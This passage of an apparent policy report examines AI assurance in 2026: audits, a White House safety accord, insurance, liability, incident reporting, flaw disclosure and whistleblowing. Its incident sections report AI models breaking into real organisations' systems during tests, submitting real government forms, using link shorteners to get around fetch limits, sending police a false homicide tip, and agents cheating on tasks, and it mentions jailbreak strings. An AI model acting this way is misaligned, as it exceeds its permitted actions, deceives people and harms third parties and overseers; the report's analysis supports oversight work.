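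The Act has different rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, but can use its own staff. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also undertake to have qualified independent evaluators test the model.

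The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked early and could not find a qualified evaluator. A public call that stays open for 20 working days counts as looking. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could qualify for it by offering terms so poor that no qualified evaluator applies. That company would still have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

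Companies sign the Code mainly because it gives them a predictable way to show the AI Office that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment to outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act, and the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate its model. Companies may prefer to choose their own assessor, which gives them some reason to sign even though the Code is voluntary.

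Accepting one set of rules can also spare a company duplicate work under another. An Illinois bill, separate from SB 315, would treat a developer as compliant with part of the bill if the developer had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice. However, an agreement to follow rules is weaker evidence of compliance than an audit that checks whether the company followed them.

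### The White House Accord

The Accord reached companies faster than any of these laws. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in December's White House statement) agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
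2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the faults they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

Several signatories had recently admitted that their models had broken out of test environments, so they had reason to want to reassure the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the White House about building public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The signatories may also have wanted to avoid stricter requirements. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

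The Accord itself had no dates. On 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, the companies accepted some.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, take on an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

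A company could meet all these dates without anyone outside it learning whether its models are safe, because the commitments leave a lot open:

- **Scope.** Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has the auditor "monitor model safety", which is a much bigger job. A company could choose the smaller one.
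- **Qualifications.** Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that nobody has defined who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real.
- **Publication.** The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The companies have not promised to show them to anyone else.
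- **Completion.** The auditor has to be under contract by the end of the year, but Stan notes that no date exists for finishing the work.
- **Penalty.** The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

The order of the dates is also odd, because companies hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards to audit against. The auditors could spend that month criticising the drafts, but they would then be checking controls they had helped to design, which Desai gives as an example of compromised objectivity.

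Starting voluntarily still has several advantages. Six companies will have auditors a year before the first Illinois audit, and legislators can learn from those contracts what access costs and which terms fail. The Accord allows for its measures to become law later. A public promise can also acquire legal force in other ways, because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims and investors can sue listed companies that mislead them. A company that announced an independent audit and then held a sham one would risk legal action, even though the Accord itself has no penalty.

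In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing by outside experts before release, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, so the scores could be too low. Even so, companies that made similar commitments kept them very unevenly, apparently with few consequences.

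The six companies will probably all hire an outside assessor by the deadline, because people would notice if they didn't. Outsiders can't as easily see how rigorous an assessment is, so the Accord does little to encourage rigour. The Accord could also weaken the demand for law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done. If Congress adopts Sacks's view, companies will have gained a good deal of freedom by making one page of promises.

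### Purchasing rules

A large customer can require an assessment without any new law. The US Defense Department, for example, long let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity when they handled sensitive but unclassified information. It began writing a certification scheme into contracts in November 2025, and scheduled the requirement for outside assessors to start in November 2026 for many of those contracts. For a contractor that depends on the department, *V* is then the value of the whole contract, which can be much more than even an expensive audit costs.

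The same stakes make the contractor afraid of failing, so it will look for an assessor likely to pass it. Purchasing staff often can't judge an audit report, so they just record that the supplier has one. Desai wants them to ask who did the assessment, whether that person had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out.

A hospital could go further and write the test into its tender. It might require the supplier to have an assessor chosen by the hospital run the summariser on 1,000 of the hospital's patient notes and report how many summaries left out an allergy. A certificate from a lenient auditor would then not help the supplier win the contract. The hospital would need expertise to write such a tender, but a group of hospitals could share the same one.

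Customers have less power over frontier developers than over the vendors that build on their models. A hospital can choose among many summarisers that run on the same few models, but it is unlikely to persuade a model's developer to admit an auditor. A national government might succeed, because it is a large customer and its approval influences others. But it may also want the model badly enough to accept it without an audit.

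Strict conditions can also shut out small suppliers. Desai warns that an assessment too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market, and suggests matching the requirements to the risk. A $2 million audit makes sense for a company with a $100 million contract, but would put a start-up selling to three clinics out of business.

### Insurance

Insurers have begun to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can add them to the general liability policies that most businesses hold. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several types of professional and management liability policy. It applies to claims connected with almost any use of AI.

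A hospital whose policy has such an exclusion must bear the loss itself, persuade its supplier to bear it or buy special cover. Special cover often comes with an assessment. Armilla, a Canadian company that arranges AI insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, tests a model first and sells a policy that pays if the model's performance later drops too far. This approach works well for faults that can be counted. For example, if a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when Armilla tested it but only 85% later, the customer might have a claim.

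The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) arranges insurance for AI agents and ties it to AIUC-1, a standard it wrote for testing them. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination, and that the testing is repeated every quarter. A supplier can use one audit to meet demands from both its customers and its insurer.

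Competition can lead insurers to accept lenient audits even when they have reasons to reject them. Cyber insurers for years sold policies based on questionnaires, and many demanded better security only after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020. Even then, they often didn't verify what customers told them. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication. Travelers discovered this after a ransomware attack. A check before the sale would have improved security more, but it would have cost money and might have sent the customer to a rival.

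Losses that happen together are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 hospitals $1 million of cover each, and each hospital has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. The average payout is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same AI model and one fault triggers every claim, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. It needs far more capital for the same premiums, and excluding these claims from cover may look prudent.

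Catastrophes are worse still, because insurers have no record of past losses from which to set a price. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and buys $500 million of cover. A rigorous audit would halve that chance. The audit would be worth

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

a year to society, but only

0.0005 × $500 million = $250,000

to the insurer. An insurer that understood the risk perfectly still wouldn't insist on an audit that cost $2 million.

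American nuclear power has a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each plant's operator buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator has to contribute. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give each AI developer a financial reason to want its rivals thoroughly audited. But the nuclear pool spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors, while an AI pool would have only a few members. The Act also caps operators' liability, so victims of a large enough accident would depend on Congress for compensation beyond the cap.

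### Liability and safe harbours

The risk of lawsuits gives companies reasons both to accept outside assessment and to avoid it. A company that might have to pay for a fault wants to find it early, but if it ignores a written finding, a victim's lawyer could use that finding against it. A legislature can ease that fear with a safe harbour, which gives a company some protection in court if it passes an approved assessment.

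Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage and would have to pay for all of it. Its expected cost is $10 million a year, so it would pay $2 million for an audit that brought complete immunity. But suppose it could also halve the risk by spending $2 million on better monitoring. Without immunity, the monitoring is worth buying because it saves the company $5 million a year on average, but with immunity it saves the company nothing. Unless the auditor requires the monitoring, the company will buy the audit and skip the monitoring, leaving its product more dangerous than it would have been without the offer of immunity.

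A shield that covered half the damages would avoid this problem, because the monitoring would still save the company $2.5 million a year, more than it costs. A stronger shield therefore increases demand for verification but relies more on the auditor to deter harm. It makes sense only if the auditor prevents harm at least as well as the fear of paying damages does.

When passing an assessment protects a company from most lawsuits, people harmed by a fault the assessors missed can go uncompensated, even if the assessment is strict. Medical devices are an example. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's full approval of a device blocks most claims under state law that its design was unsafe. The case concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a patient's heart procedure. The FDA's review is far more demanding than anything now available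 for AI.

Europe is using liability with less protection for companies. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, and people can claim compensation for injury from a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court will presume that a product is defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if its maker refused to disclose relevant evidence. This makes keeping good records safer than keeping none, and an outside audit is one way to check whether they would stand up in court, though complying with the rules doesn't give a company immunity.

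California and Connecticut let companies use verification as evidence without making it decisive. An audit is therefore less valuable to a company than it would be if it granted immunity, so fewer companies may want one. But a plaintiff's lawyers can ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor tested and what the company did about the findings. A company that expects those questions has a reason to pay for a rigorous audit, because a lenient one could embarrass it in front of a jury.

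## Sharing information about incidents, flaws and threats

A jury can read what a company wrote about its own failures, which gives the company a reason to write little and tell nobody. Auditors may visit only once or twice a year, and between visits outsiders learn of a problem only when someone who knows about it chooses to tell them.

| Kind of information | Who tells whom | Example | What the teller risks |
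|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | A company tells a regulator, the people affected or the public about harm or a near miss | The maker of the summariser reports that a missed allergy nearly led to the wrong drug | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Flaw disclosure | Whoever finds a weakness tells the company that can fix it | A researcher finds a prompt that gets past a model's filter | A closed account or a lawsuit |
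| Threat information | A company under attack warns others what the attackers are doing | A developer notices criminals using a new trick to get help with hacking | Exposing its own defences and helping its rivals |
| Whistleblowing | An employee tells an authority or the public what the employer has not | An engineer reports that a manager ignored a warning | Losing the job |

### What keeps people quiet

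Whoever gives a warning bears the burden of doing so, though most of the benefit goes to other people. Confidentiality, competition law and fear of liability add to that burden.

Companies cut details from their warnings to keep secrets from attackers and rivals, sometimes leaving nothing that anyone can learn from. Employees have usually signed confidentiality agreements, so they need permission or legal protection to say more.

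Competition law limits what rivals may discuss. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, so one developer can fairly safely warn another about a new attack. An agreement between developers to delay a model, or to avoid a risky way of building one, is much closer to what the law forbids, even if they have a good safety reason.

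Liability can make it cheaper for a company to hide an incident than to report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company finds an incident nobody else has noticed, and that reporting it would cost $3 million in penalties and legal claims. If the company says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the incident comes out anyway and costs $20 million, so silence costs $2 million on average, $1 million less than reporting. Reporting would become cheaper than silence if a rule cut the cost of an honest report to $1 million, or if inspections raised the chance of discovery to 20%.

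American officials have sent mixed signals about AI companies' liability. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not be a liability shield for AI companies, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. By November, the White House's AI task force was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. These positions are compatible if regulators are more lenient with companies that report their incidents and victims can still sue. In that case, though, relief from regulators would remove only part of the $3 million.

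### Warnings between companies

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable weaknesses, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and worrying capabilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement focuses on severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Signing it let the companies' lawyers settle questions of confidentiality and competition law once, before an emergency.

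The Forum has published little about how often members use the agreement or how quickly warnings arrive, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. Non-members, such as hospitals and small developers, get no warning unless a member chooses to pass one on.

Many industries use an information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) to get warnings to more companies. A member sends a warning to the centre's staff, who can remove the member's name, add what they know from other reports and pass the warning on. American banks have had one since 1999. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share AI security threats across critical industries. The centre would reach organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, but the plan gave no opening date.

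Such a centre would probably need legal protection for its members. A 2015 American law shields companies from lawsuits and competition claims when they share signs of a cyberattack under its rules. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before extending it temporarily. The law is also designed for cases with an attacker, so it may well cover a prompt that defeats a filter, but probably not a warning that a model broke out of a test on its own.

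### Public databases and legal duties

Most entries in the AI Incident Database come from news reports. Anyone can use it to see what kinds of harm recur, as Brundage and colleagues did when they checked their list of risks. But it misses most incidents that the press doesn't report, such as most cases where an AI system leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes, and a rise in entries may only mean that journalists have become more interested in AI incidents.

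Legal reporting duties can reveal incidents that journalists never hear about. The main duties for frontier developers are in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it.

| | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
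| What counts | Death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a model escapes control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

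The break-in at Hugging Face tested the incident reporting rules in California and the EU. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold, probably because nobody was hurt. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, which suggests large gaps in the reporting laws.

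On 4 August, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on an incident in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. The Institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The Institute's report also revealed a weakness in its own practice, and the Institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

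California's Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports it receives confidential and will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, nobody outside the state government can judge how much companies report. The summary will contain little about near misses, because most of the law's definitions require someone to have been hurt. Lowering the threshold would cover more near misses, but companies might then overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Aviation handles near misses through a separate, confidential system.

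### What makes pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, and the system now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

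Several features of the system encourage people to report:

- NASA can't punish anyone.
- Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to the database.
- A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.
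- Staff send out safety alerts and a monthly bulletin, so pilots can see that someone reads the reports.

The protection from punishment is especially clever, because it gives pilots a selfish reason to report a mistake before they know whether anyone noticed.

AI companies could copy most of these features, but anonymity would be hard to preserve. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but if six developers belonged to a system, a random guess at which one sent a report would be right one time in six. A single detail, such as the kind of test or the date of a training run, could identify the company.

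A pilot who reports an incident mainly fears punishment from the regulator, which can promise not to impose any. An engineer at an AI company would be reporting the employer's mistakes and perhaps its trade secrets, and the same promise from a regulator wouldn't stop the employer from firing the engineer.

An AI company may not know that it has an incident to report, whereas pilots usually notice when they have flown at the wrong altitude. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened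 in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million picked out by a first pass and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic found the fourth break-in only because an outsider had asked for records. A confidential reporting system for frontier developers would therefore have to come with outside access to logs. A copy of NASA's system might work much better for the thousands of hospitals and businesses that use AI. Their staff can see many of the mistakes themselves and are numerous enough to stay anonymous.

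### How to disclose a flaw

Software companies and security researchers have an established routine for handling weaknesses, called coordinated disclosure. For a prompt that gets past a model's filter, it would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher records the prompt, the version of the model and how often the trick works.
2. The researcher sends this privately to the company. If nobody answers, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in.
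3. The company confirms receipt, reproduces the problem and decides how serious it is.
4. The company works on a fix, and the two sides agree on a publication date. Google's security researchers made 90 days a common limit.
5. One of them warns other companies whose products have the same weakness.
6. They publish the flaw, credit the researcher and leave out details that attackers could still use.

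Researchers who find a flaw can report it privately to the company and set a date for publishing it. The delay gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the deadline pushes it to act on the report. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT would leak parts of its training data if they asked it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published their findings 90 days later.

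AI makes some of these steps harder. A trick may work three times in a hundred, so a company that tries it once could wrongly dismiss the report. A fix may block the researcher's exact wording but miss a paraphrase. Warning other companies matters more than usual, because the same attack can work on rival models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to develop strings of characters that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form and a centre that would pass reports to every affected developer.

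Many AI flaws are unrelated to security. A nurse who notices that an AI summariser leaves out allergies when it summarises long notes has found a serious flaw, but a programme that pays only for security bugs might reject the report.

Outside researchers also risk losing their accounts or being sued, because testing a filter properly can mean asking for things that the company's terms forbid. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which companies would promise not to sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed the disclosure rules. Companies would also protect these researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vet applicants or by setting up an independent process for appealing suspensions.

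The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue, and research on racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

The main objection is that someone trying to get instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. Vetting deals with most of this problem, because applicants have to describe their work before they start. A company could still block a dangerous request immediately and let a reviewer decide afterwards whether to restore the account. The promise not to sue carries less risk, because a company could still sue anyone who hid a flaw or sold it.

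### The false police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

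| Date | Who found out |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Nobody; the police system marked the tip as spam |
| 28 September | Anthropic, from its test logs |
| 7 October | The Philadelphia police, from Anthropic |
| 9 October | The public |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the September date. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* attributes the date on which Anthropic told the police to the police themselves. The police called the 81-day delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days. Telling the police within a day of finding it would have shortened the delay by eight days, while checking the logs every day could have shortened it by more than two months.

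The police could hardly have found the problem themselves. They had the tip in their records, but according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Even an officer who read the tip could not have told from the text that an AI wrote it.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on what Claude could fetch. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was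 supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October.

Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, saying that some had asked it not to and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The White House task force had told the company that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Those aims can conflict, because an organisation with an unrepaired server has good reason to stay anonymous for a while. Anthropic could give the affected organisation and a regulator the full facts at once and publish the details after the repair. The police and a State Department official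 identified their own cases.

No law clearly required the report, since nobody was hurt. The task force responded that disclosing and remedying incidents was "not optional" for any AI company, but it named no penalty, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report incidents. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

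### The cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and withheld their methods.

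The usual routine for disclosing a flaw doesn't suit this case. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single company can fix them, and everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods after 90 days would help attackers while most of the internet was still exposed.

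Withholding the name of the algorithm is harder to justify. A bank with hundreds of systems would like to know which to replace first, and people who hold bitcoin whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected. But attackers would also learn where to look. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced a flaw in the internet's address system and withheld the details so that companies could install a fix. Other experts worked them out within two weeks. The bank can also act without the name, since it has to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards anyway, and the companies say those are not affected.

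Secrecy left the public with a confusing message. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, a statement from the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements can be true if attacks are still difficult but some information has to stay secret for decades. Outsiders did not have the technical facts they needed to check the claims.

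They can't check how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses either. Anthropic and OpenAI say they did so "promptly", but they are not publishing exact discovery dates. In Philadelphia, the dates showed how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. The companies may have a good reason to withhold the dates, because they could hint at how hard the discovery was. An outside reviewer could still compare the dates in private and say whether "promptly" was fair.

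Telling the government first gave officials time to prepare. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, and advance notice could help it do both.

A weakness may not stay secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third developer with a similar model could probably do the same.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can sometimes tell outsiders what their company won't, but the law protects only some of these disclosures. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. An engineer who tells METR about a danger can't rely on SB 53, because METR is not one of these recipients. Large developers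 must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. In the EU, the AI Office has run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025, and the EU's general protection for whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

In late August, METR published its report on the break-in. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, METR's contact for the Hugging Face investigation, along with two other safety employees, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

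OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not published the specific reasons. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

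Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model.

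The two sides disagree most clearly about whether OpenAI had a clear rule when Korbak spoke to METR. If the rule existed in writing and he broke it, the company had reasonable grounds to act against him, because a company that can't control its secrets is unlikely to give evaluators access. If it wrote or tightened the rule afterwards, it punished him for doing his job. OpenAI could let its board's safety committee, or an outside lawyer both sides accept, compare the dates of the rule and the conversations without revealing what he told METR.

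The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents and found several. METR was also an assessor in OpenAI's November pilots. Those pilots gave narrower access than Altman had promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

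The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff is harder to observe. They have learned that sharing information carelessly, or perhaps just sharing it with METR, can get them fired, but the public statements don't make clear what is allowed. A cautious employee will withhold more from every assessor, including information OpenAI would have been happy to share. The letter asks the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is right. Legislators could also add licensed assessors to the people to whom staff can safely report a danger. An assessor already bound to protect the company's secrets is a less risky recipient than a journalist, and better able than most officials to judge whether the warning is serious.

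## Shared tools, computing power and joint testing

An assessor usually has to run the model to judge whether a warning is serious. Suppose three organisations hear that the hospital's summariser leaves allergies out when it summarises long notes. Each needs thousands of notes, software to run them through the system, computing power and people who can recognise a bad summary. If each assembles all of this separately, the work costs about three times as much and the results may be hard to compare. Shared infrastructure consists of the resources that many assessors use and none could easily supply alone.

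### Who can be expected to pay

Who pays for each part depends largely on whether one assessor's use leaves less for the others.

| Part | Does one assessor's use leave less for others? | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | No | Governments and donors |
| Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) | Not at first, but each use may expose the questions | Governments, donors and industry groups, again and again |
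| Computing power | Yes | The assessor, or a cloud company that gives free credits |
| Model access | A little, because queries use computing power and deeper access takes up the developer's staff | The developer |
| Secure facilities | Only when they are full | Governments to build them, users through fees |
| Trained people | Yes | Employers, with public money for training |
| Lasting funds | Yes | Donors, governments or a levy on developers |

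Open software, like the lesson from a near miss, is a public good. Anyone can copy the software without taking it from anyone else, so every assessor would prefer that somebody else write it, and self-interested assessors will supply too little of it.

Benchmarks are free to copy, but they become less useful as models master them or see the answers in training. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists nine tests in the company's current index and fourteen "legacy" tests. At least four of the legacy tests are earlier versions of tests now in the index. Funders should therefore expect to pay for replacement benchmarks too.

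An employer that spends a year teaching someone to test models may lose that person to an AI company the next year. Employers will therefore train fewer people than the field needs, which is the main argument for subsidising training.

### Four tools in use

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect in 2024 as free, open-source software for writing and running tests. A test has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. For the summariser, the dataset would be patients' notes with a list of the allergies in each. The solver would ask for a summary, and the scorer would check whether every allergy appeared in it. Inspect logs each step, so a second assessor can repeat the test on another company's model or find out whether the scorer made a mistake.

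MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, also supplies the test questions. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of harm. Developers can practise on one set of 12,000 English prompts, while MLCommons keeps another 12,000 hidden for official tests. Specially trained models mark the answers, and each system gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". A "good" system gives about as many unsafe answers as a reference set of freely available models, so that grade doesn't mean the system is safe enough for a hospital.

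Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests with a checklist about how a company manages its AI. The government launched it in 2022 and made the software open-source in 2023. Companies usually run it on their own systems, so the result is a first-party assessment. AI Verify sets no pass mark. Its foundation also maintains Moonshot, a tool for testing language models that Singapore later used in the joint government tests.

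The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December. The tracker has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run each new model release on them and publish every result, but keep the questions private. On a benchmark of 25 scenarios that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

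Gray Swan collects new attacks through public contests and has paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. In November's contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. Buyers can compare the models far more easily with these results than with 24 separate company reports. Gray Swan also sells products for securing AI, so it benefits when buyers worry about the results.

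### How much money there is

In the six months to mid-August 2026, METR raised commitments of around $71 million for its evaluations, research and incident investigations. This is a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator, but donors may pay it over several years. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest $1 billion over five years, which averages $200 million a year per company, nearly three times what METR raised in those six months.

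METR gets most of its money from foundations and individual donors. It also has support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations even from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it extensive free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company ended this free access, METR would have to pay for the computing power or do less testing.

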